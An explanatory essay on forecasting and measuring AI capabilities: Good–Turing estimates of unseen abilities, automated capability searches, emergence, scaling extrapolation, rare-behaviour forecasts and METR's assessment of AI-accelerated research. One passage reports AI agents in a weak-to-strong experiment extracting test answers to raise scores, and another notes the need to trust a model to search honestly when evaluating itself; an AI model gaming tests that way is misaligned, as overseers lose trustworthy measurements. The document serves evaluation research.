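A search can go on indefinitely, so it helps to know how much it is still likely to find. In 1953, I. J. Good, who later wrote about the intelligence explosion, published a method that he had developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, the number of things seen exactly once is evidence about the chance of seeing something new next. The Good–Turing estimate is

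P(next probe finds a new kind) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of probes and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose testers run 500 probes of a model, each of which reveals one kind of ability, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next probe reveals a new kind is about 40/500, or 8%. If the testers set aside one of the 500 probes at random, there is a 40/500 chance that its kind appears nowhere among the other 499. The chance for the next probe is nearly the same, because it is compared with 500 earlier probes instead of 499.

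The 8% depends on how testers define a kind of ability, since merging similar abilities usually leaves fewer that appear just once. It doesn't measure the chance of finding something dangerous or the share of the model's abilities that remain hidden. There could be a few undiscovered kinds that are fairly easy to find or thousands that are extremely rare.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied an extended version of the method to language models' knowledge. They repeatedly asked models to name mathematical theorems, checked databases to remove invented ones, and counted how often each real one appeared. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the researchers estimated that it would name about 1,189 if they kept asking for another hundred times as long. Without the database check, invented theorems would inflate the estimate, because they often appear only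 once. There may be no such database for an unfamiliar skill.

The estimate also assumes that every probe is an independent draw from the same source. If all 500 probes were about programming and writing, the 8% would apply to further probes on those subjects but not to biology. A search that learns from its own results also violates the assumption. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods from ecology to software testing and found that they worked reasonably well even with a tool that directs its search towards new behaviour. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimates for such tools substantially understate the remaining risk, because the chance of reaching a particular error rises as the tool builds on earlier finds. An engineer who trusted the estimate might therefore stop testing far too early.

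Discoveries that arrive together cause the opposite error. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run of a program reaches a long, rarely used section of code. Now 1,021 pieces of code have appeared exactly once, and dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives three runs and an estimate of 3%. The same correction would make sense for an agent that reveals twenty new skills in one long session.

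The calculation also fails if the model changes between rounds. Suppose an updated model has a new skill that 1% of probes would reveal. The chance of missing the skill would be less than 1% if all 500 probes used the updated model, but about 61% if only the last 50 did. The testers could truthfully report 500 probes in either case.

In the experiment with GPT-4o, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. That suggests the search was unfinished, but the 20% is not a Good–Turing estimate, because the scientist was deliberately avoiding earlier tasks.

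### What the searching model misses

The results of a search depend heavily on which model does the searching. Lu and colleagues ran three combinations for 5,000 rounds each:

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

When testing the same subject model, Claude found more than twice as many tasks as GPT-4o. A developer who had used only GPT-4o could not have known which tasks it had missed. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models, which should help as long as they don't all miss the same tasks.

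But the larger number may exaggerate the difference. Nine of Claude's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. These tasks combine words and topics in new ways, but it isn't clear that they test many new abilities. None of the 25 clusters that GPT-4o found is about attacking computer systems or making weapons. The researchers asked for surprising tasks, not dangerous ones, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may avoid proposing them.

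The problem is worse when the subject is much more capable than the scientist, because a model is unlikely to write a task that requires a kind of attack it has never conceived of. Using the strongest model as its own scientist partly solves this, but the developer then has to trust that model to search honestly and judge its own work.

Automated search is most trustworthy in hacking and programming, because running the code can show whether an attack worked, as it did with HAWK. A weak model judging a plan for a biology experiment has no such check, so a search that finds nothing alarming in biology is much less reassuring.

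Lu and colleagues also used single questions with text answers of at most 1,000 tokens, so their search could not have found anything that takes an agent hours of work with tools. The models they used are now old. Current models would surely propose harder tasks and judge them better, but the models that developers need to examine have improved too.

### When the search produces something hazardous

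Discovering that a model can do something dangerous may require having the model do it. If a task is to find a new way to break into a system, the model may find one. The search's archive then becomes a collection of attacks, already scored by how well they work.

Lu and colleagues ran all generated code in isolated containers and told the scientist not to use the internet. Isolation can stop a program from doing damage, but it doesn't make a written method safe to read. They published their complete archives, which was reasonable for tasks such as riddles and card games. In a search for dangerous skills, developers would need to decide who may see the results before they know what the results are. Biology has some rules for this problem.

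The same loop can also create capabilities. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that develops new tasks and models together, merging existing models to produce ones with different skills. Lu and colleagues also suggest that models could learn from the tasks their program discovers. A company that fed its search archive back into training could turn a rare dangerous ability into a reliable one, so keeping hazardous tasks out of the training data would be wise.

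## Forecasting a capability before it appears

Tests and searches reveal what an existing model can do, while a forecast concerns a model that is still in training or not yet started. A developer who expected next spring's model to be able to break into well-defended networks could prepare tests and safeguards and decide which employees should have access on the first day. How well a capability can be forecast depends partly on whether it appears gradually or suddenly, which researchers have disputed since 2022.

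### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. It called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them simply by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models came from the scoring. More than 92% of the reported cases on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

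The cause is the same compounding of errors that held back GPT-3's arithmetic. On a task with 50 independent steps, all of which must be right, the effect is extreme:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Someone who records only completed tasks will see almost nothing for a long time and then a leap, even if step accuracy improves steadily.

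Schaeffer and colleagues explain where many apparent jumps come from, but the jumps are still surprising in practice, because harm usually depends on completing the task. An attacker who gets 49 of 50 steps right may still not have broken into the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company, though on average it got only a few steps further than its predecessor.

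Measuring step accuracy makes a forecast possible in principle, but a small error in predicted step accuracy leads to a large error in predicted task success. If a developer forecasts 98% accuracy per step on a 50-step task and the true figure is one point higher or lower, success on the whole task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The steps are also not independent, because an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. If a model with 95% step accuracy learned to repair half its mistakes, its step accuracy would in effect be 97.5% and its success on the whole task would rise from 8% to 28%, but a chart of first-attempt accuracy would show no change.

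Later work has supported both sides. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt reported in 2025 that apparent jumps became gradual when they trained every model on material relevant to the test before testing it. However, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found an abrupt change that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain, because Howe measured it on a continuous scale. The change was in copying, the skill that lets a model predict the second half of a random sequence that repeats itself. In Pythia, a family of small public models, repetition made the correct token only about 2% more probable after about one billion tokens of training. At the next public checkpoint, after about two billion, it made the token roughly 16,000 times more probable.

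These results are compatible, partly because Wei and Schaeffer compared models of different sizes, while Howe followed single models through training. As of 2026, it seems that the scoring method explains many of the reported jumps, that some skills do switch on quickly, and that averages over many tasks hide both effects.

### Extrapolating from training loss

The oldest forecasting method starts from training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers train several small models with different amounts of compute, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the large model they plan to build. Loss falls very regularly as compute increases. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

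A loss figure doesn't reveal whether a model can write a working program, so developers need a second curve for task scores. For a set of programming problems, OpenAI used

average of −log(pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*),

where *C* is training compute, and *α* and *k* are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose, for illustration, that the quantity on the left halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and that all the problems are equally hard. If it starts at 4, the pass rate is 1.8%. It then rises to 14%, 37% and 61% over three tenfold increases. The apparent jump comes from a simple curve that someone could have fitted in advance.

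OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's performance on these problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the right answers on a set of science questions, then converted this into a predicted score. The forecast was slightly too low.

The method can't show how far away a dangerous capability is if small models always fail at the task. OpenAI included only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there was no pass rate to extrapolate. Trends can also reverse as models grow. Earlier models had done worse with size on a reasoning test called hindsight neglect, but GPT-4 did very well.

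Training loss has also become a less complete guide to capability. Since late 2024, developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can make a model better at programming without making it better at predicting text in general. A curve fitted before that change would miss this improvement.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

If small models always fail at a task, developers can give them extra training on it, called fine-tuning, and see whether they start to succeed. Charlie Snell and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) and found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more fine-tuning data, the skill appears in even weaker models.

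The forecaster needs a series of models of increasing strength and a set of examples of the task. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each model on different amounts of data and recorded, for each amount, how strong a model had to be before its performance jumped. They then fitted a curve relating this threshold to the amount of data, and extended it back towards the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. This gives an estimate of how strong a model must be to do the task without special training.

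They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already improved sharply, using only the weaker models to make the forecasts. In some cases they could accurately predict whether a model trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability. OpenAI extrapolated much further, over a thousandfold increase in compute, but for problems that the small models could already solve occasionally.

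Using the method to forecast a dangerous capability means training models to do something dangerous, so a developer would have to protect both the models and the training examples. The forecaster also has to name the task and collect data on it, which is impossible for a capability nobody has thought of. But for a known skill such as writing exploits, this seems to be one of the more promising methods, because it produces a signal while ordinary models still score zero.

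### Estimating rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer may also want to know what a finished model will do when millions of people use it. As explained above, 1,000 attempts without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic got more information from such a sample by estimating how likely each query was to produce the behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did.

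The forecaster needs a sample of realistic queries and a way to estimate the very small probability that each one produces the behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, this probability can be calculated from the model's probabilities for each token. The forecaster then examines only the queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that, for these queries, −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries sampled, where *p* is a query's probability of producing the behaviour. Engineers use a similar pattern to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

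Suppose that the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of *e*⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, of producing dangerous behavior, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. The tenfold increase in queries halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the most dangerous of a million queries will have a probability of *e*<sup>−1.25</sup>, or about 29%. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous behavior.

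Jones and colleagues compared forecasts from small samples of queries with the results of larger ones, for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The forecasts were useful for up to a thousand times as many queries. They are approximate, because a small error in the slope of the fitted line becomes a large error in the predicted probability. The test queries must also resemble the real ones, but attackers may write queries quite unlike any in the sample. The method forecasts one model's behaviour across many uses, so it can't show what the next model will be capable of.

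### Precursors inside a model

Developers can also look inside a model during training for a component that forms before the capability does. Howe tested this on copying, because researchers already knew how models copy text. Language models contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text. During training, one type of head comes to take information from the token immediately before the current one, and the heads that do the copying use its output.

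Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point. A program measured how strongly any early head attended to the previous token and raised an alarm when this score reached 0.10. In the typical run, copying appeared 975 steps after the alarm, a lead of about 15% of the training so far. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within it for all 15 others. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast was also correct for all 10 new models of a different width and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. A rule based on training loss ranked the original models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the capability as it appeared.

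Howe also built models that could not learn to copy, to see whether the alarm would go off anyway. It never did in the original language, but it went off in all ten models trained on another language, where looking at the previous token was useful in itself. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying. Testing the rule only on models that eventually learned to copy would not have revealed the problem.

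The results concern one simple skill in models with two layers. Nobody knows the precursors of most capabilities that would worry a developer, such as planning a long attack. In separate experiments on simpler networks, Howe tried a probe that didn't need correct answers. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it failed on fresh runs and had mainly been detecting Howe's changes to the training. Leading companies also can't train a large model 30 times to calibrate an alarm. For now, the research is probably more useful as a standard for judging claims of early warning, since a warning needs a measured lead time and false alarm rate.

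### A joint scale for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to long forecasts because models soon reach the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale. They extend the formula given earlier for the chance of passing a single task to average scores on whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*)),

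where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and the added term *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as enough other models connect their tests.

Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and compute, yet the best models' estimated capability rose in nearly a straight line over time. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of these estimates, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and updates it as new models appear.

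To forecast a particular skill, one can place a test of that skill on the scale and see when the line reaches it. For example, if a hacking test is 1.1 units harder than a test on which today's best model succeeds half the time, the line reaches it in two years. Uncertainty in the slope gives a range of about 20 to 29 months. The true uncertainty is larger, because a model's skill at hacking may differ from its general level. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming than their general capability implied, and worse on a test of recognising locations. They also think the scale probably overstates the difficulty of new benchmarks that few models do well on, which would make the predicted dates for the hardest skills too late.

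High scores may also overstate how well a model does real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by forecasting the following year as if it were September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend could not account for such models.

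This change is clearer in later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, measured its error over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models progressed two to three times faster than the others.

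Several other rising curves fit the data almost as well, so we can't tell from it how fast progress will be a few years from now. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A computer can also check the results of hacking, but not those of many biological tasks, so a forecaster should not assume the faster trend applies to every capability.

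### Did the trends anticipate the models of 2026?

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its index, which makes it possible to check. A straight line through the nine record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by about 13 points a year. Extending it into 2026 gives these results:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Forecast score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
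| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 157.2 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.0 | 161.7 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 160.7 | 162.5 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 166.2 | 174 | +7.8 |

All of the line's forecasts up to June fell within the index's 90% confidence interval for the model, but by November the best model was about seven months ahead of the line. A developer who had used the line to plan would have had much less time than expected.

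In April, Claude Mythos Preview departed from Anthropic's own trend. Anthropic uses a version of the index that includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. It fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depended heavily on where the second line began. Starting at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a ratio of 1.86, with the rate rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Starting at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, gave a ratio of 4.3, with the rate rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

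A slope measured over two months is a poor guide to the next year. It seems better to measure how far Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend line. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. The error bars are wide because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model. Anthropic notes that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

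Mythos Preview's lead may have been larger at hacking. Epoch AI estimated a lead of seven months at writing exploits, based largely on four sets of tests, including ExploitBench and AISI's cyber ranges. *How good is Mythos?*, an earlier analysis, had found some of the evidence compatible with either no lead or a lead of several months. Strong models had already nearly mastered every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so nobody could have extended a trend in that skill or said how far Mythos Preview departed from it.

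Scores on a particular task can rise steeply with a small gain on the general scale, as they do in the 50-step example. A lead of five to seven months could therefore be enough to explain why the model's success at exploiting Firefox flaws rose from 1% to 72%. A forecaster could have been wrong about general progress by only a few months and still have been very surprised by this result.

Forecasts for later models depend on whether Mythos Preview was a single step up or the start of a faster trend. Models a year later would still be about 6 points above the old line if it was a single step, and about 19 points above it if the rate of progress had also doubled. The first evidence favoured a step. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the old line, and Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either. But both came from a smaller class of model,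 so they were a weak test. In June, Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Fable 5.2's score in November makes a faster trend more plausible again, although it comes from a different index.

Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not caused the bend in its trend. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had given them little help. It shared more detail with outside reviewers but not with the public. The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it can't show what the model later contributed to research.

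### Forecasts by people and by AI models

People have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from forecasters with a good record on other subjects. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, by June 2022, but the best model solved 50%.

A more recent forecast of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, started from the trend and was still too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the record was about five hours and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had become faster, but soon decided that even this was too low.

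The forecast depends heavily on which years the trend includes. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, new data have confirmed the faster rate, about tenfold a year. A five-hour time horizon would grow to about 16 hours after a year at the slower rate and about 50 hours at the faster one.

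AI models know a great deal of research, but that may not enable them to forecast advances reliably. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The strongest, GPT-5.4, picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

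All six models also predicted dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 was late by nine and a half months on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by more than a year. The design of the test probably exaggerates this error. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a sensible forecaster who allowed for later dates would look too slow. But the models' predictions were too late again on a question asked in advance. In April 2026, the researchers asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

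Given the same background material, people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, while GPT-4o, one of the models tested, correctly answered 52.5%. This is only modest evidence that people forecast AI advances better than models do, because GPT-4o is an old model and the participants answered after many of the events had happened, though the researchers had told them to skip any event they recognised.

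More capable models can make worse forecasts than less capable ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models for a range of possible values for quantities such as measles cases, house prices and the size of a simulated empire. The more capable models did better over short periods. Over long periods, they did worse when accelerating growth broke off, because their forecasts were too confident that the growth would continue. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that Brazil might end its 1980s hyperinflation with a currency reform, but still forecast a price level about seven million times too high.

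When Merrill and colleagues replaced accelerating growth with steady growth, the more capable models did better again, even though the growth still broke off. They did not test forecasts of AI progress, but several measures of AI capability have shown the accelerating growth on which the more capable models did worse. Together, the two studies give a developer reason to expect forecast dates that are too late for individual advances and forecast growth curves that are too steep over long periods, and these errors may not cancel out.

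### Why automated research weakens extrapolation

Every method described here assumes that some relation in the observed data will still hold over the forecast period. Automated research can change that relation, because the purpose of AI research is to change how inputs turn into capability.

Ho and colleagues describe the relation in a simple form:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is how much a given increase in compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units a year, although the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Growing compute provides most of the rest of the total of 0.55.

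If automated research doubled the rate of improvement in algorithms while compute grew as before, capability would rise by about 0.85 units a year. After one year, a forecast from the old trend line would be 0.3 units too low, which is more than six months of progress at the old rate. The acceleration factor, which compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one, would be only about 1.5, because compute growth would not have sped up. If automated research found a training method that made better use of large amounts of compute, *k* would change too, and forecasts from small models would no longer apply to large ones.

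Automated researchers can raise a finished model's performance by building a better scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A forecast based on training compute will miss this gain and underestimate the model's capability. Automated researchers can also cause forecasts to be too high by raising a score without improving the skill it is supposed to measure, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did when they extracted the test answers.

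Changes to training can also make precursors less reliable. When Howe halved either the learning rate (which controls how much a model changes at each step) or the amount of data processed per step, the delay between the alarm and the capability more than doubled. A rule that predicted the capability a fixed number of steps after the alarm would have been wrong. The alarm still came after about 84% of the time needed to reach the capability, and a forecast based on this share was right for all five new models at another learning rate. But Howe advises rechecking an alarm after any training change that could alter its timing. AIDE², the automated system described earlier, proposed 99 changes to a research agent in eight days. If a system changed the way a large model is trained that often, nobody could recalibrate the alarm each time.

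The problem may be manageable for a time. Human researchers have also changed algorithms constantly, yet the broad trends have often continued, perhaps because many separate improvements average out. Automated researchers still need compute to test their ideas, which limits how quickly they can change anything. If automation increases gradually, a forecaster who refits the trend line every month may never be far wrong.

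Refitting helps only after the change has started to appear in the scores. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but their method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. If a real doubling occurred in one out of five periods and the method never missed it, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. A developer would need other evidence before acting on an alarm, but there may be little time to gather it, since a new model took the top place on Epoch AI's index every month or two in the first half of 2026.

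## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Besides following benchmark scores, outside experts can examine a company's internal research to estimate how fast it is progressing and how much of that speed comes from AI. Developers could use these estimates to judge how soon the next capabilities will arrive and how long their last round of tests will stay useful.

### How quickly an evaluation goes out of date

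Suppose that time horizons double every *d* months. After *a* months, the best model's time horizon will be 2^(*a*/*d*) times what it was at the time of the test. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put it at about 3.6 months. The difference matters a lot for old results:

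| Age of the result | Growth since the test, 7-month doubling | Growth since the test, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

At the current rate, a six-month-old result understates the best model's time horizon about 3.2-fold, almost as much as a year-old result would at the older rate. If the doubling time halved again, a six-month-old result would understate it tenfold. The result may still be accurate for the model tested, but it is a poor guide to the models a company is using now. These figures apply mainly to software work, and results from tests of biology skills may go out of date more slowly.

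Testing also takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs in one time horizon evaluation should take about a day, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check the runs for cheating. On the current trend, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks, which is tolerable, but by about 60% in eleven weeks, the time METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic.

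A developer's safety margin has to allow for this growth. In the earlier example, the developer acted at a score of 35% because training could add 10 points before the next evaluation. If progress became twice as fast, training would add 20 points in the same period, and the developer would have to act at 25%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of the speed-up is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. However, they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased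 models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored above the company's earlier trend. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

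| Analysis | Current rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An acceleration factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old rate. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation.

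METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Consistent with this, the people behind Mythos Preview's advances told Anthropic that AI had given them little help.

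AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The speedup therefore seems to have come mostly from people working with AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers can see the scores behind the 1.9 but not METR's reasons for the 80%, which Anthropic redacted.

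An earlier case suggests that the published wording can matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the unpublished version that METR read that the true factor was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

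The result was higher than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who models AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Expectations about when AI could complete long research projects have also changed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study, said that if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. On the latest trend, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to two months of full-time work in just over a year, although only on well-specified tasks.

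### Other explanations for the acceleration

Mowshowitz points out that public models' scores alone are compatible with Mythos Preview being a single step up rather than the start of a faster trend, but that the unreleased models in METR's data make that reading hard to defend. Those unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. A forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If so, a developer who used the 1.9 figure to predict the next year's progress would expect too much, because part of that figure would come from a jump that might not happen again.

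A more serious objection is that Anthropic may only have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started to rely on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. On this view, each company sped up once, rather than the industry speeding up twice, and coding agents may have contributed little to Anthropic's acceleration.

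This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as a reason its estimate could be too high. But it does not easily explain Claude Fable 5.2, which in November was about seven months ahead of a trend line fitted only to reasoning models. If the industry had sped up only once, its best models should have stayed near that line. One model is not much evidence. The next year should make the answer clearer, because a late switch to reasoning models would give Anthropic a new but steady rate of progress, while growing help from AI should make the rate keep rising.

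### Longer tasks and harder measurement

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first measures how long skilled people take on most of the tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

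By May 2026, METR was running out of long tasks and warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its older collection had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the choice of tasks often made time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves would have lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%.

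In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that are harder to score. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, and they were improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months is not much shorter than METR's January 2026 estimate of about 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. The new pace is only about 1.2 times as fast, well below the 1.9 times for Anthropic. The two numbers measure different things, since time horizons cover public models from many companies and METR has changed the tasks. Still, the time horizons alone would be much weaker evidence of a recent acceleration.

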